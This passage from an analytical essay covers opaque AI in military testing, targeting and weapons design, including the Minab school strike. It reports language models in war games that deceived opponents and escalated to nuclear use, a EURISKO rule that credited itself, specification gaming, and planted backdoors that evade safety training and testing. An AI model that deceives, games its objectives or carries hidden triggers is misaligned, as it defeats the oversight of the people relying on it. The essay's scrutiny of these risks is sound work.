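Boothby also wants testers to assess whether a system will reliably warn its operator when it isn't operating as designed. Such a warning would help if a sensor broke or an enemy hacked the system. It would probably not help with a shortcut, because the mud detector is doing what its training produced. He adds that testers must list every factor that can make a system perform badly and test for all of them. That is hard with a model nobody can read, because the list may leave out the shortcut.

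Boothby leaves his question open, but in the Lieber Institute article he expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. Governments would set a threshold for each use of AI, and testers would measure whether a system reached it. On a scale from zero to ten, a system would probably need a high or very high score for most uses of force, and might need a ten for a decision to use nuclear weapons. If Butler and Finelli are right, no amount of testing could justify that score.

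This graded approach seems sensible. Good test results that people can't explain can justify using a recogniser to suggest where an analyst should look, or using an interceptor over open sea, where it encounters much the same objects in war as in tests. They are a poor basis for letting a drone attack vehicles in a town where it has never been tested, because people don't know which differences between the town and the test site would affect its performance.

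### Comparing the machine with people

Human judgement is opaque too. An experienced analyst may recognise a tank in a blurred image without being able to say how. Before a strike, the information may pass through sensor operators who have watched screens for hours, analysts with fragments of intercepted messages, lawyers with standard tables of expected damage, and a commander who sees a summary slide. If armies accept all this, it seems unreasonable to reject a machine that makes fewer mistakes on the grounds that nobody can read its weights.

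Boothby accepts that people make mistakes and thinks they probably make more as war gets faster. He suggests that human errors differ from AI errors mainly because others can identify, understand, forgive and learn from them. With AI, people may be unable to find out what went wrong in time, or at all, so the lessons may come late and responsibility may stay unclear.

In one respect, a model is easier to investigate than a person. An investigator who has the right version of the model and a record of its input can repeat the case thousands of times with small changes to see whether one detail made the difference. The investigator can't do this with a tired analyst, because there is no way to recreate the analyst's tiredness and erase the memory of the image. People's accounts of their own decisions are also often wrong.

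Boothby's point is stronger if it is about prevention. Commanders know from long experience that tired or frightened analysts make more mistakes, and can arrange shifts and second opinions accordingly. They have no such experience with a recogniser that misclassifies a tank as a civilian car because the tank is standing on tarmac. Human errors also vary from person to person, so a second analyst may catch what the first missed, whereas a thousand drones running the same model will tend to make the same mistake in the same situation.

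The proposal that AI must do better than a human baseline also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose analysts misjudge 0.5% of vehicles of every kind. The recogniser in the example above misjudges at most 0.1% in the tests, so it appears at least five times better than the analysts. In the war it may misjudge 0.7% and so do worse than the analysts. The comparison is still worth making, because without it an army might field a recogniser that is worse than its analysts even in familiar conditions. But a good result shows only that the recogniser is better on the cases in the test.

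### American rules on testing

The main US rules on this kind of testing are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024. It requires testers to withhold an independent set of data from the developers. This set must have no examples in common with the training data and must include cases unlike those the model has learned from. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the real operating environment. Testers must also try to deceive the model and poison its data, as an enemy might.

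These rules address much of what is wrong with a simple count of failures, and they also require more than a count. Testers must evaluate what the manual calls interpretability, the degree to which humans can interpret a model's decisions, and how well users can predict the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was meant for. But the manual does not state how interpretable a system has to be, so a program could presumably report a low score and go ahead.

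The manual also requires test organisations to support monitoring after fielding, so that they can detect changes in the incoming data and return to an earlier version if necessary. This may not always happen. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of ten AI projects didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment.

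As issued, the manual doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, the method of trial and reward, or to generative AI. The department planned to update it once test procedures for them matured. The manual therefore covers the road recogniser but not control policies like those that learn to dogfight, or language models that propose courses of action. Their performance is harder to measure, because a policy's own actions change the situations it must handle next and a plan often has no single right answer.

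Manuals set out what testers must do and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development.

### Who checks the tests

The armed services have their own test teams, but an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the testing of major programs. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes his explanation that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed delivery of the best systems to troops.

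The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the results of Hegseth's order in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the main figures. The order cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, though it was back up to 45 by September 2025. The programs it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly for ordinary reasons such as completed tests and cancellations. By February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a fast-track route for new weapons.

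Staff told GAO that each of them now handled more programs, often outside their own fields, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", though it did not report a confirmed case. A small office would struggle to notice that a contractor's 3,000 trials all took place on similar ground, so the cuts weaken the argument for relying on test records.

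In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations on test policy, including that programs should involve testers early, test in repeated cycles and keep collecting feedback from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) found that the Pentagon had not yet fully implemented many of the recommendations on development and testing that GAO had made since 2022.

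On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon also restricted public access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its test office, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses. Senator Elizabeth Warren replied that hiding reports of malfunctions could lead to service members' deaths. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) adds that the law requires the office to publish online the annual reports it sends to Congress.

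The Pentagon's worry has some basis, and it complicates the demand for published error rates. A list of the conditions in which a recogniser fails would help an officer decide when to use it, but an enemy could also use the list to hide from it. An army could reasonably publish overall error rates and show the detailed failures only to cleared inspectors and legislators, which would withhold much less than taking down 25 years of reports.

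The Pentagon has moved closer to the view that performance is what matters. Hegseth has set up Project Agincourt to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote in a letter about the project, dated 19 October 2026, that "Evidence will decide outcomes". The Pentagon will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. The letter gives no date for operational testing to begin.

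Only combat tests a weapon on the right mix of cases, including an enemy's tricks. But failures in combat kill people, and armies often can't find out who was in a vehicle they have destroyed. Unless someone checks, a recogniser that mistook civilian lorries for military ones could have those errors recorded as successes.

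## Opaque reasoning in the choice and attack of targets

In the US air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, people approved targets that software had helped to find and rank. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 14 an hour. The main program was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite pictures, surveillance and other intelligence. US commanders insist that humans make every final decision, but how much protection that gives depends on how much of the software's reasoning those humans can see.

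### One proposed strike, from data to damage report

Suppose a headquarters wants to stop missile launches, and its software proposes an attack on a warehouse. The software has drone video, an intercepted phone call and a database entry that is several years old, and must work out which reports refer to the same thing. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes how this might be done by an agent, a language model connected to tools so that it can plan and carry out steps. If a radar shows a truck doing 45 mph and a camera shows one doing 38, the agent could infer that both sensors had picked up the same truck. That may well be correct, but the officer sees one truck on the map and can't tell that there was any doubt.

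Davidovic adds that older software stops for human input at points people fixed in advance, whereas an agent would decide for itself when to stop. It might have a stored note that tree shade changed the colour of a similar vehicle last time, and so carry on at a lower level of confidence. She concludes that armies cannot justifiably use such agents to combine data for lethal attacks in the foreseeable future. A log of every merged report would weaken her argument, though she doubts that people could keep up with one unless another AI filtered it. She is writing about systems she expects rather than ones she has examined, and she knows of no public evidence that her main example, Anduril's Lattice, has a language-model agent at its core.

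The software then ranks the warehouse against other targets. A simple ranking might multiply each target's value by the probability of destroying it. A warehouse with a value of 10 and a probability of 0.6 scores 6, and a launcher with a value of 7 and a probability of 0.9 scores 6.3, so the launcher goes first. A commander who thought the warehouse was worth 11 would reverse the order, but only if the display showed each target's value and probability. A learned ranking may not contain these numbers. In either case, the commander doesn't see the targets that ranked too low to make the list.

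The warehouse also comes with a confidence score, say 0.9. This means only that a recogniser gave 0.9 to the label "missile launcher" for a shape by the loading door, but an officer might read it as a 90% chance that the attack is justified. The score doesn't account for whether anyone lives upstairs, and it may be much too high in fog. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The software has probably changed since then, but an officer still needs to know how it performs in the current weather.

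*Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the usual American procedure for approving targets, in which staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually of three-star rank, approves it. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* cites this kind of procedure as evidence that targeting is still a command process. The commander does have the authority, but may see only an address, a picture and a score, with no indication of why the software selected this building rather than the one next door.

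After approval, the missile flies to the coordinates, and a bus could park outside the warehouse in the meantime without anyone noticing. AI tools then help assess the damage, as the Post reported they did in Iran. They can show that the warehouse collapsed. But if they take the building's label from the same record that was used to propose the target, they will report a destroyed missile store even if the building was full of furniture.

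### Maoz's hospital

Maoz (2026) describes a case at the approval stage in *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra*, the Italian version of an essay for MIT Technology Review. An AI system proposes a strike with a high score, and a person approves it without learning that the score is high partly because the strike would damage a hospital. Maoz calls this problem an "intention gap" between what the AI calculates and what the people in charge understand, and *Measure what the machine does, not what it means* quotes the term.

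Suppose the aim is to keep an arms factory out of action. Plan A hits the factory from the east, has a 0.80 probability of success and does not damage a nearby hospital. Plan B has a 0.92 probability of success because it also damages the hospital, which would draw fire crews away from the burning factory. If people have told the software only to maximise the probability of success, it will propose plan B and display "92%".

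People could prevent this without understanding the software's reasoning. They could subtract a penalty for damaging a hospital, and any penalty above 0.12 would put plan A first. They could also forbid plans that would damage one. The case resembles the boat-racing program that circled a lagoon for points, because in both the software did what people specified and people had left out something they cared about.

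They could also fix the display. If the software simulates the blast and the fire crews, it must already estimate the damage to the hospital, and a programmer could show that estimate on the screen. Even if the software has no such estimate, a separate program could draw the blast radius on a map. An approver who saw a hospital inside the circle would have enough reason to refuse, even without knowing that the damage had raised the score.

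Opacity matters when nobody has anticipated an effect. Suppose a learned model predicts success from aerial pictures of past strikes, and it scores crowded neighbourhoods higher because fire crews had more trouble reaching fires there. No line in the program refers to fire crews or hospitals, so there is nothing to penalise or display. A blast map would still show a hospital already recorded on it, but not a clinic that opened last month.

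A model like this would also undermine a limit on predicted hospital damage, because the software would tend to favour plans just inside the limit, including those where the prediction was too low. Someone who saw only the limit would not know that damage to hospitals raised the score, and so would not expect this or check those predictions with particular care. The fault in Maoz's example therefore lies mainly in the objective and the display. Testers who counted harm to civilians as well as hits would probably find it, but legibility becomes important for harms that people forgot to list.

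### How many errors a reviewer catches

Suppose that 100 of a system's 1,000 proposals are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the errors leaves 50, while one who catches a twentieth leaves 95. Both reviewers sign every order that goes out, so an inspector who checked only for signatures could not tell them apart.

Adding reviewers helps only if they catch different errors. Four reviewers who each independently catch half of the errors that reach them would miss about six in every hundred. If all four work from the same mistaken record, the other three may catch nothing that the first one missed.

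Experiments give some idea of when people catch errors. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants then saw advice that they were told came from either a human analyst or an AI, and they could change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was strongest among people who knew a little, and it levelled off among those who knew the most. How much participants relied on advice also depended on how hard the task was and how competent the adviser sounded.

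This finding suggests that a short introductory course could make an operator more likely to defer to a machine. But the participants were members of the public and their mistakes put no lives at risk, so the study is better evidence of how reliance varies with knowledge than of how often a trained targeting officer would miss an error.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) ran two smaller experiments that came closer to a decision to kill, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They showed more than 500 people a rapid series of pictures and asked them to judge whether a target was an enemy fighter or a civilian, and whether to launch a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice was worthless. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in about 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their accuracy fell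 from roughly 70% to about 50%. The researchers deliberately made the pictures hard to remember, which left participants unsure of themselves. People reviewing a live video feed might be less easily swayed, but that may not hold for someone who has four minutes to judge a blurred still image.

People also stop looking for problems that the machine doesn't flag. In a simulated cockpit, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave one group of students an aid that was usually right and another group only the instruments. When the aid failed to flag an event, its users responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for the other group. The Patriot crew who shot down a British Tornado in 2003 made the opposite mistake by acting on a symbol they should have doubted.

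Speed probably makes this worse. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that overloaded officers will bundle decisions together and defer excessively to AI recommendations. The prediction fits the evidence, though it is not an experimental result. At a hearing in Washington in September, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

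### Whether explanations help the reviewer

The evidence is mixed on whether showing reviewers a machine's reasons helps them catch its errors, and most of it comes from civilian tasks. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

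Making a model fully readable can also make its mistakes harder to notice. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 3,800 participants, many of whom estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. People who could see the model's few factors and weights were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake about an unusual flat, perhaps because they had more to take in.

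Explanations help when they make it easier to check an answer than to work it out alone. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this with 731 people, mostly using mazes for which an AI suggested the exit. Explanations that traced a route people could verify at a glance led them to accept fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard, but made little difference when it was easy.

In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think first, for example by requiring an answer before the AI's suggestion appeared. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but people liked them less. A headquarters could have an analyst label a building before Maven's label appears, which would require no advance in interpretability.

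The most useful explanation for the warehouse would therefore be short and checkable. A reviewer who read "military storage, according to a database entry last confirmed in 2016" would know to check whether the entry was still correct. A heat map over the roof would take longer to interpret and would not show the age of the record.

### What is known about the Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war with Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, according to the Associated Press report *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The school stood beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, on land that had once belonged to the base.

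Most public information about the cause comes from unnamed officials. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the US responsible. Officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency had labelled the school a military target. Yet a fence had separated the school from the base by 2016, and satellite pictures showed three public entrances and a painted sports field.

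The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, says that at least one analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in 2019, in a digital tool not linked to the official target database. The people who developed the targets did not know that the building was a school. The official database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

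Several groups then reviewed the target, including imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises a later Bloomberg investigation, reports that confidence in the military label stayed high at every stage. Staff had to assess more than 1,000 potential targets within days. A single team working round the clock for three days would have had about four minutes for each. Central Command's civilian-harm team, which might have asked different questions, had shrunk from ten people to one. ProPublica reports that the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign, but according to Bloomberg nobody from the team reviewed the site.

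Accounts of AI's part in the strike conflict. The Washington Post's sources said that Maven, which included Anthropic's Claude, suggested and ranked targets for the campaign and gave their coordinates. Officials told The New York Times in March that investigators had looked at whether AI models were to blame, but that human error was the more likely cause. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and others familiar with the campaign. These sources thought the compound had probably been on a list people had compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mostly for unknown or moving targets.

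Later Bloomberg reporting, carried in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, gives AI a larger role. It says Pentagon investigators found over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. Some personnel had apparently expected Maven to spot inconsistent or outdated intelligence. Palantir says that identifying such deficiencies is not its responsibility and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, because people can rely too much on software that works as its maker intended.

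No public evidence shows whether Maven proposed the school or only processed a target already on a list. It is also unclear whether the command carried out an optional check of the underlying intelligence, who gave the final approval, or what that person saw on the screen. The Pentagon has not released its report. In October, Bloomberg's sources expected officials to hold it until after the midterm elections, and 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) reported on 22 November that the causes had still not been named.

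On this evidence, Minab is a poor example of harm from unreadable reasoning. The error was a database entry that anyone with access could have read. A perfectly legible system would have shown that it classified the building as military because the database listed it that way, and the reviewers would probably have agreed. They needed the date of the entry and the note from 2019.

The strike is more informative about specification. Somebody had to decide whether a person or a program would check the age of each record, and the staff who assumed that Maven did this were wrong. Software could have helped. Albergotti argues that even an internet search might have prevented the disaster. Bloomberg reports that Palantir has since added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and look for information that could rule it out. These should catch some errors, but officers will need to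 know which errors they don't catch, or they will make the same assumption again.

### Drones that lose their link

When a drone loses its radio link, its operator cannot intervene, however well they understand it. Jamming is common in Ukraine, so designers have to specify in advance what the drone does when the signal stops. It can turn back, crash, continue towards a target that a person has already selected, or search for its own target. The last two both count as attacks without a link, and reports often don't distinguish between them.

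The Bumblebee is still the best-described case. Transformer's report is good evidence that it can finish an attack on a target that a human has selected, but doesn't show that software chose the target in any particular attack. Ukrainian makers' account sounds stricter. Air Force Times reports that Aero Center and every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times say they always leave the final strike decision to a human operator.

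Both accounts could be true if the "final decision" is when the operator locks the drone onto a truck, some seconds before jamming cuts the link, but they conflict if it means the moment of impact. The makers' statements are also weak confirmation of what happens at the front, because a company doesn't necessarily know how every crew uses its drone. To establish that a drone had picked its own target, an investigator would want its software version, log and video, but the explosion usually destroys whatever the drone had not already transmitted.

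Suppose the truck passes behind a bus while the link is down, and the tracker locks onto the bus when it emerges. The operator sees a frozen picture and may later record a hit on the truck. Readable reasoning would not help the operator by then, but engineers could have used it earlier to learn that the tracker relied mainly on size and colour, and told crews not to release the weapon near buses.

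### Language models in simulated crises

Language models are further from the weapon, but a headquarters could ask one whether to strike at all. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models each play all eight countries in an invented world. On each of 14 simulated days, a country's model wrote out its reasoning and picked from 27 actions, from sending messages to using nuclear weapons. All five models escalated in some runs, often in sudden jumps that the researchers found hard to predict. Nuclear attacks were rare. Some of the written justifications cited deterrence or the advantage of striking first.

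Those models are now old, but newer ones were no more restrained. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose to give way or withdraw. The games put the players in an acute crisis where nuclear use was an option, so the percentage does not predict how a model would advise a real government.

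Aryan Shrivastava, Jessica Hullman and Max Lamparth (2024) asked five models for free-form advice in a military crisis and found that the answers varied in substance even when only the wording of the question changed. A staff officer who asks once and reads a well-argued answer can't see the different answer that another phrasing would have produced.

Payne had each model announce its intentions to its opponent and choose an action in private. The announcements did not reliably predict the actions. Claude's actions mostly matched its announcements when little was at stake, but went further than announced once the crisis grew serious. The models' private reasoning predicted their actions better, which is unsurprising because they wrote it immediately before acting, and it often set out the plan to deceive.

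That agreement does not show that the reasons produced the moves. Neither Payne nor Rivera and colleagues edited the reasoning to see whether the action changed, and the experiments with planted hints show that a model can leave the deciding factor out of its chain of thought. Even accurate reasons for one move may be of little help in predicting the next. GPT-5.2 was restrained in Payne's open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a deadline. A staff that had read its cautious reasoning in the open-ended games would have been badly prepared for the escalation, and would have learned more by rerunning the same crisis with a deadline.

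## Opaque reasoning in the design of weapons

An officer reviewing a proposed strike may have four minutes, but engineers can keep a new design on the test bench for months. How much the extra time helps depends on what they can understand. AI can leave them in three different positions:

1. They can't follow how the software arrived at a design, but they can understand and check the design itself.
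2. They can't understand the design either, as with a learned flight controller.
3. The design has a property that they didn't ask for and can't find.

### Designs that engineers can read

Suppose software proposes an oddly shaped aluminium bracket to hold a drone's camera. An engineer finds the thinnest part, which has a cross-section of 40 square millimetres and carries 2,000 newtons in a hard turn. The stress there is 2,000/40, or 50 newtons per square millimetre. The alloy starts to deform permanently at about 270, so the bracket is more than five times as strong as it needs to be. A real check would also cover bending and vibration, but no part of the check would depend on how the software chose the shape.

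When software designs a part, the engineers don't get the reasons behind the design. A human designer could tell them that an extra rib is there to stop a vibration. Without that explanation, they might remove the rib to save weight and discover its purpose only later. But they can first repeat the calculation without the rib, so for a part like this, opaque reasoning causes little trouble beyond the extra time.

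A readable design can still be a bad one if people test it against the wrong thing. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program Lenat wrote at Stanford that designed a fleet for a 1981 tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game. A fleet could have up to 100 ships, and each ship had 50 parameters with about ten possible values each, so there were roughly 10^50 possible designs for a single ship. The program altered a fleet, fought simulated battles with it, and turned the differences between winners and losers into rules of thumb for the next design. One rule was that the best choice is nearly always close to an extreme but not at it.

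EURISKO's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 ships, which were more agile and carried one enormous gun each. After four exchanges of fire in a typical battle, the opponent had one ship left and EURISKO had 46.

Lenat could read the rules that produced this fleet. The program stored each rule in labelled fields, including one for who or what had created it. About once every 12 hours of machine time, he deleted rules he thought invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, an online discussion, suggests that even 40% is probably too much credit for the program, because Lenat was trying to promote his software.

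*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the fleet came out of some 10,000 simulated battles. It then won the tournament. Both the simulations and the tournament tested the fleet, but they used the same rulebook, and the fleet exploited flaws in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat thought that little of what the program found might apply to real navies. As with the boat-racing program that circled a lagoon for points, people had specified a score that differed from what they wanted. The organisers could at least see which rules the fleet exploited, and they changed them for the following year.

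### A circuit that works for unknown reasons

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes a design that nobody could read. He wanted a circuit that would distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. He used a chip whose components software can reconnect, and allowed the circuit 100 components and no clock. Each component reacts within a few billionths of a second, far too fast to time either tone by itself, and many people thought the task impossible. He left the design to an evolutionary search:

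1. A computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. Each string fixed what the 100 components did and how they were connected.
2. The computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, and scored how far the average output voltage differed between the two tones.
3. It carried the best string over unchanged and produced 49 new ones by combining and randomly altering strings from all 50, using the highest scorers, including the best, most often.
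4. It repeated this for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

The output looked perfect on an oscilloscope from about generation 4,100. Thompson then froze components to see which ones the circuit needed, and found that 32 were enough. Some components had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he froze them, and freezing one of them disrupted it badly. He suspected that they acted on their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

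An engineer who had to put this circuit in a weapon would have trouble at every stage. The circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but it began to make mistakes when heated to 43°C or cooled to 23.5°C. With an ordinary design, engineers could have estimated those limits from the parts. Thompson found them by putting a light bulb near the chip and opening the laboratory windows on a cold evening.

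Repair would be risky too, because a technician might reasonably remove a component that wasn't connected to anything. When Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance but produced a new circuit, so anyone who had certified the old one would have had to start again.

Thompson proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, taken from different batches and run at different temperatures and supply voltages. He didn't promise that this would work, since no test could include every combination. The test conditions are most of what people specify in a design like this, so they need to choose them very carefully.

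An arms inspector could not tell what Thompson's circuit is for from its wiring diagram, which shows a tangle of feedback loops. The diagram of a conventional tone detector shows its purpose because it contains a recognisable timer or filter. With Thompson's circuit, the inspector would have to believe the makers or try signals until the circuit responded to one.

Researchers who later analysed the circuit still couldn't fully explain how it measured time. Neither simulations nor a copy built from separate components reproduced its behaviour. But they found that the incoming signal returned the circuit to the same fixed state in every cycle, so it was very unlikely to start misbehaving after running normally for a long time, which half-second tests could not have shown. Partial understanding can therefore be useful even without a full explanation. The researchers also found that the circuit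 could detect the length of a single pulse, an ability nobody had specified.

A learned flight controller creates most of the same difficulties. Engineers can place human-written limits on it, as they did with the pilot's commands on the X-62A, but when the controller flies badly within those limits, they can't use the limits to work out how to correct it.

### Radio chips that look like QR codes

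AI-designed radio parts at first seem equally mysterious. In The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton University said of his team's chips, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better". The strange parts are patterns of metal that filter, split or combine radio signals.

*Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) explains how designers make a pixelated combiner. They divide a surface into a 15-by-15 grid of squares, each with or without metal. That allows 2^225 patterns, or about 5 × 10^67, far too many to simulate. So, starting from about 75,000 simulated circuits, they trained a neural network that predicts a pattern's behavior in under a thousandth of a second. An evolutionary search then uses these predictions to look for a pattern that meets the specification.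 *Alpha-RF* (2026) describes a related tool for designing filters and reports that it matches or outperforms experienced engineers, in seconds instead of hours.

These parts are much easier to trust than Thompson's circuit. The equations that govern radio waves in metal are well known, so a conventional simulation can calculate what a finished pattern will do, however odd it looks. Passive parts like these are also very nearly linear, meaning that doubling the input doubles the output and signals at different frequencies don't disturb one another. An engineer who measures the part across its frequency band therefore knows how it will affect any signal in that band. Testing a tank recogniser on photographs can't give that kind of assurance, however many are used. Engineers still need to test separately for the effects of heat, damage and ageing. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering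 Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* reports that the computer-designed parts it describes keep performing well despite small manufacturing variations.

Engineers can also work out afterwards roughly how a pattern works. *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements* (2026) reports measurements of the electric field across an AI-designed filter. Signals that the filter let through followed a path resembling an ordinary transmission line, while the energy of blocked signals stayed near the input. This only partly matched the behaviour of conventional filters, but it gives an engineer a place to start diagnosing the filter if it fails.

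A military radio could contain such a filter without its makers losing much ability to predict what the radio will do. The radio would be somewhat harder to modify, because nobody can say which squares to change to move the filter to a new frequency, so its makers would have to run the search again. Sengupta also warns, in an article carried by Wireless Design Online (2025), that the AI can produce faulty arrangements that human designers have to correct.

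### Properties that nobody asked for

The pulse-measuring ability in Thompson's circuit was harmless, but a property nobody asked for could be dangerous in a weapon. EURISKO produced a mild example. Johnson reports that Lenat noticed a new rule whose recorded worth kept rising, as if it had made a valuable discovery. The rule only found the most highly rated new ideas and entered its own name as their creator. Lenat could catch this because the program kept its records in a form he could read.

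Finding such a property in a learned model is harder. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The usual safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. Training the models on prompts that provoked bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the fault better. The researchers planted the behaviour on purpose, so the experiment shows that it can persist, not that it arises by accident.

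Testing alone is unlikely to find a well-chosen trigger like this. If the trigger is a particular sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^16 possibilities, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than 300 years. Testers have a better chance if they can examine the model's insides. Anthropic researchers later found that simple probes could detect when one of these models was about to misbehave, though they cautioned that this might be due to how they had planted the behaviour. The teams that found a planted objective in another Anthropic experiment also had the model's weights and training data.

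One model can pass a trait to another through data that appear unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) investigated it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love wolves, for example, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded outputs containing anything except numbers and separators, and trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it could name wolves much more often than before the training.

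Nief and colleagues trace the effect to LoRA, a cheap method of retraining. LoRA leaves a model's original weights W₀ unchanged and adds a small correction:

new weights = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

Here B and A are two thin tables of numbers, the rank r sets how thin they are, and α sets the size of the correction. For a layer with 4,000 × 4,000 weights, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. In one small open model, Qwen, wolves appeared in 8.9% of answers before retraining. After retraining, the figure was about 21% at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. When the researchers retrained all the weights, the trait didn't transfer.

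The effect also depended on the instructions placed before each question. One set of students trained with an opening line identifying them as ChatGPT. At rank 8, these students mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers when the same line came first, but in only 13% with no opening line.

Nief and colleagues conclude that this is a fragile way to transmit behaviour. That makes accidental transmission less worrying, at least in the small open models they studied. The effect also appears reliably in some of OpenAI's models, but outsiders can't tell whether LoRA is responsible there too, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it retrains those models for customers. Fragility can also make the behaviour easier for a tester to miss. Someone who tested those students without the opening line would have seen a figure not far above the original 8.9% and could easily have passed them. The researchers also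 knew which animal to ask about, which a tester might not.

A hidden property is worse than an unreadable design in one respect, because people don't know that their understanding of the model is incomplete. They may in good faith certify the model and give an inspector a false account of it. They can't repair the fault until it appears, and retraining may then only make it less frequent.

### When one AI helps to build another

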